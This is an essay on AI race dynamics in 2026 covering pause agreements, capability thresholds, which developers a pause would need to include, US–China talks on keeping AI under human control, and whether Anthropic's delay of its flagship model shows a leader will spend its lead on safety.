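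The two kinds of legal limit would also affect the gaps between developers differently. Suppose a leader is 16 months ahead at the old pace, but everyone now works four times as fast, so the lag is only four months. If a law slowed everyone to the old pace, the follower would need 16 months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader's position would be much safer. A capability threshold would narrow the gap instead, because the leader would have to stop there until it had adequate safeguards while its followers kept improving. Several developers could end up just below the threshold, ready to race as soon as regulators raised it.

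Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the suspicion that Amodei mainly wants to protect Anthropic, noting that the company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Amodei's preference for the threshold is some evidence against this, because Anthropic could lose its lead under it.

In a related objection, David Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Higher fixed costs would reduce the number of firms the market can support, but most of the excluded firms would be distant followers, which add little to the race pressure on the leaders.

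### Which followers an agreement has to include

An agreement to pause has to include every developer that could overtake the leader before the pause ends. The table uses the capability gaps from August 2026 to count the leader and every developer that could have caught up before the pause ended.

| Length of pause | Followers at the old pace | Followers at four times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
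| 2 months | 2 developers | 8 developers |
| 6 months | 4 developers | At least 11 developers |
| 12 months | 10 developers | At least 11 developers |

At the old pace, a two-month pause would have needed agreement only between Anthropic and OpenAI. If followers had automated their research, the same pause would have needed agreement among eight developers, three of them Chinese. Automated research could therefore make an agreement harder to reach even if no new developer joined the race.

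These counts assume that every follower could keep improving after it caught up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks America's lead over China is larger than Amodei believes, particularly in the ability to push the frontier forward. If he is right, American companies could pause together for longer than the table implies.

By late November, the best Chinese model was about 14 months behind in capability. If China didn't join an American pause, the pause could therefore last about 14 months before Chinese developers caught up at their old pace, seven months at twice that pace, and three and a half months at four times that pace. This explains why Amodei, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, wants to combine a slowdown with chip restrictions, better security and action against distillation, all of which would slow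 China down and give American developers more time.

They could also make an agreement with China less likely. According to Alberto, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from decisions about AI. Chinese officials have little reason to join an agreement when they read that the United States will slow down only if China stays behind.

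### The US–China dialogue

The US and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good testing practices, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims would limit how fast either country develops AI.

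Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

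Two governments should find it easier to cooperate than ten would, and no other country is close enough to the frontier to undermine an agreement soon. But each government would have to control all of its own companies and believe that the other was doing the same. A secret training run is harder to detect than a missile test, and Amodei warns that verification would be difficult.

A reporting channel could still reduce race pressure a little. If one side paused after an accident, it could explain the danger and ask the other side to check its own systems. The channel could also correct false beliefs about how close a rival is, although in Armstrong and colleagues' model, accurate information can make a close race more dangerous. Trump opposes international rules that would restrict AI, so a binding limit on the pace of development looks unlikely while he is president.

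### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

All of this assumes that a developer with time to spare would use it for safety. The developer might instead use the time to sell more products, extend its lead or gain political influence with its AI. A leader that could pause for 5.5 months but paused for only two weeks would do less safety work than two close rivals that both obeyed a 60-day limit.

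Anthropic's decision to delay its next flagship model is some evidence that a company will slow down without being forced to. It postponed the main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if the safety work isn't ready in January. At twice the old pace of progress, six weeks is equivalent to up to three months. Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index at the time, so it could lose its place at the top.

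Anthropic's six-week delay is a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because smaller research projects have continued and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had also just completed the largest IPO in history, so it had the money to wait. The delay is weak evidence about what it would do if stopping for a year meant giving up superintelligence to a rival.

Amodei argues that staying near the front lets a company move the industry towards better practices. He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies often become more interested in it. But he acknowledges that being ahead also makes the rest of the field move faster. Zvi objects that rivals copy the race to superintelligence as well as the safety practices, and he considers those practices inadequate anyway.

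Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Zvi doubts the company would recognize this in time. Outside evaluators could help, but he says the companies haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Employees might instead press the companies to stop. According to Ya Libnan, many at OpenAI and Anthropic already think their companies' most powerful internal models are too dangerous to release, and some want to stop training new ones. If the nearest competitor were far behind, managers would have fewer excuses to ignore these employees, though they could still do so.
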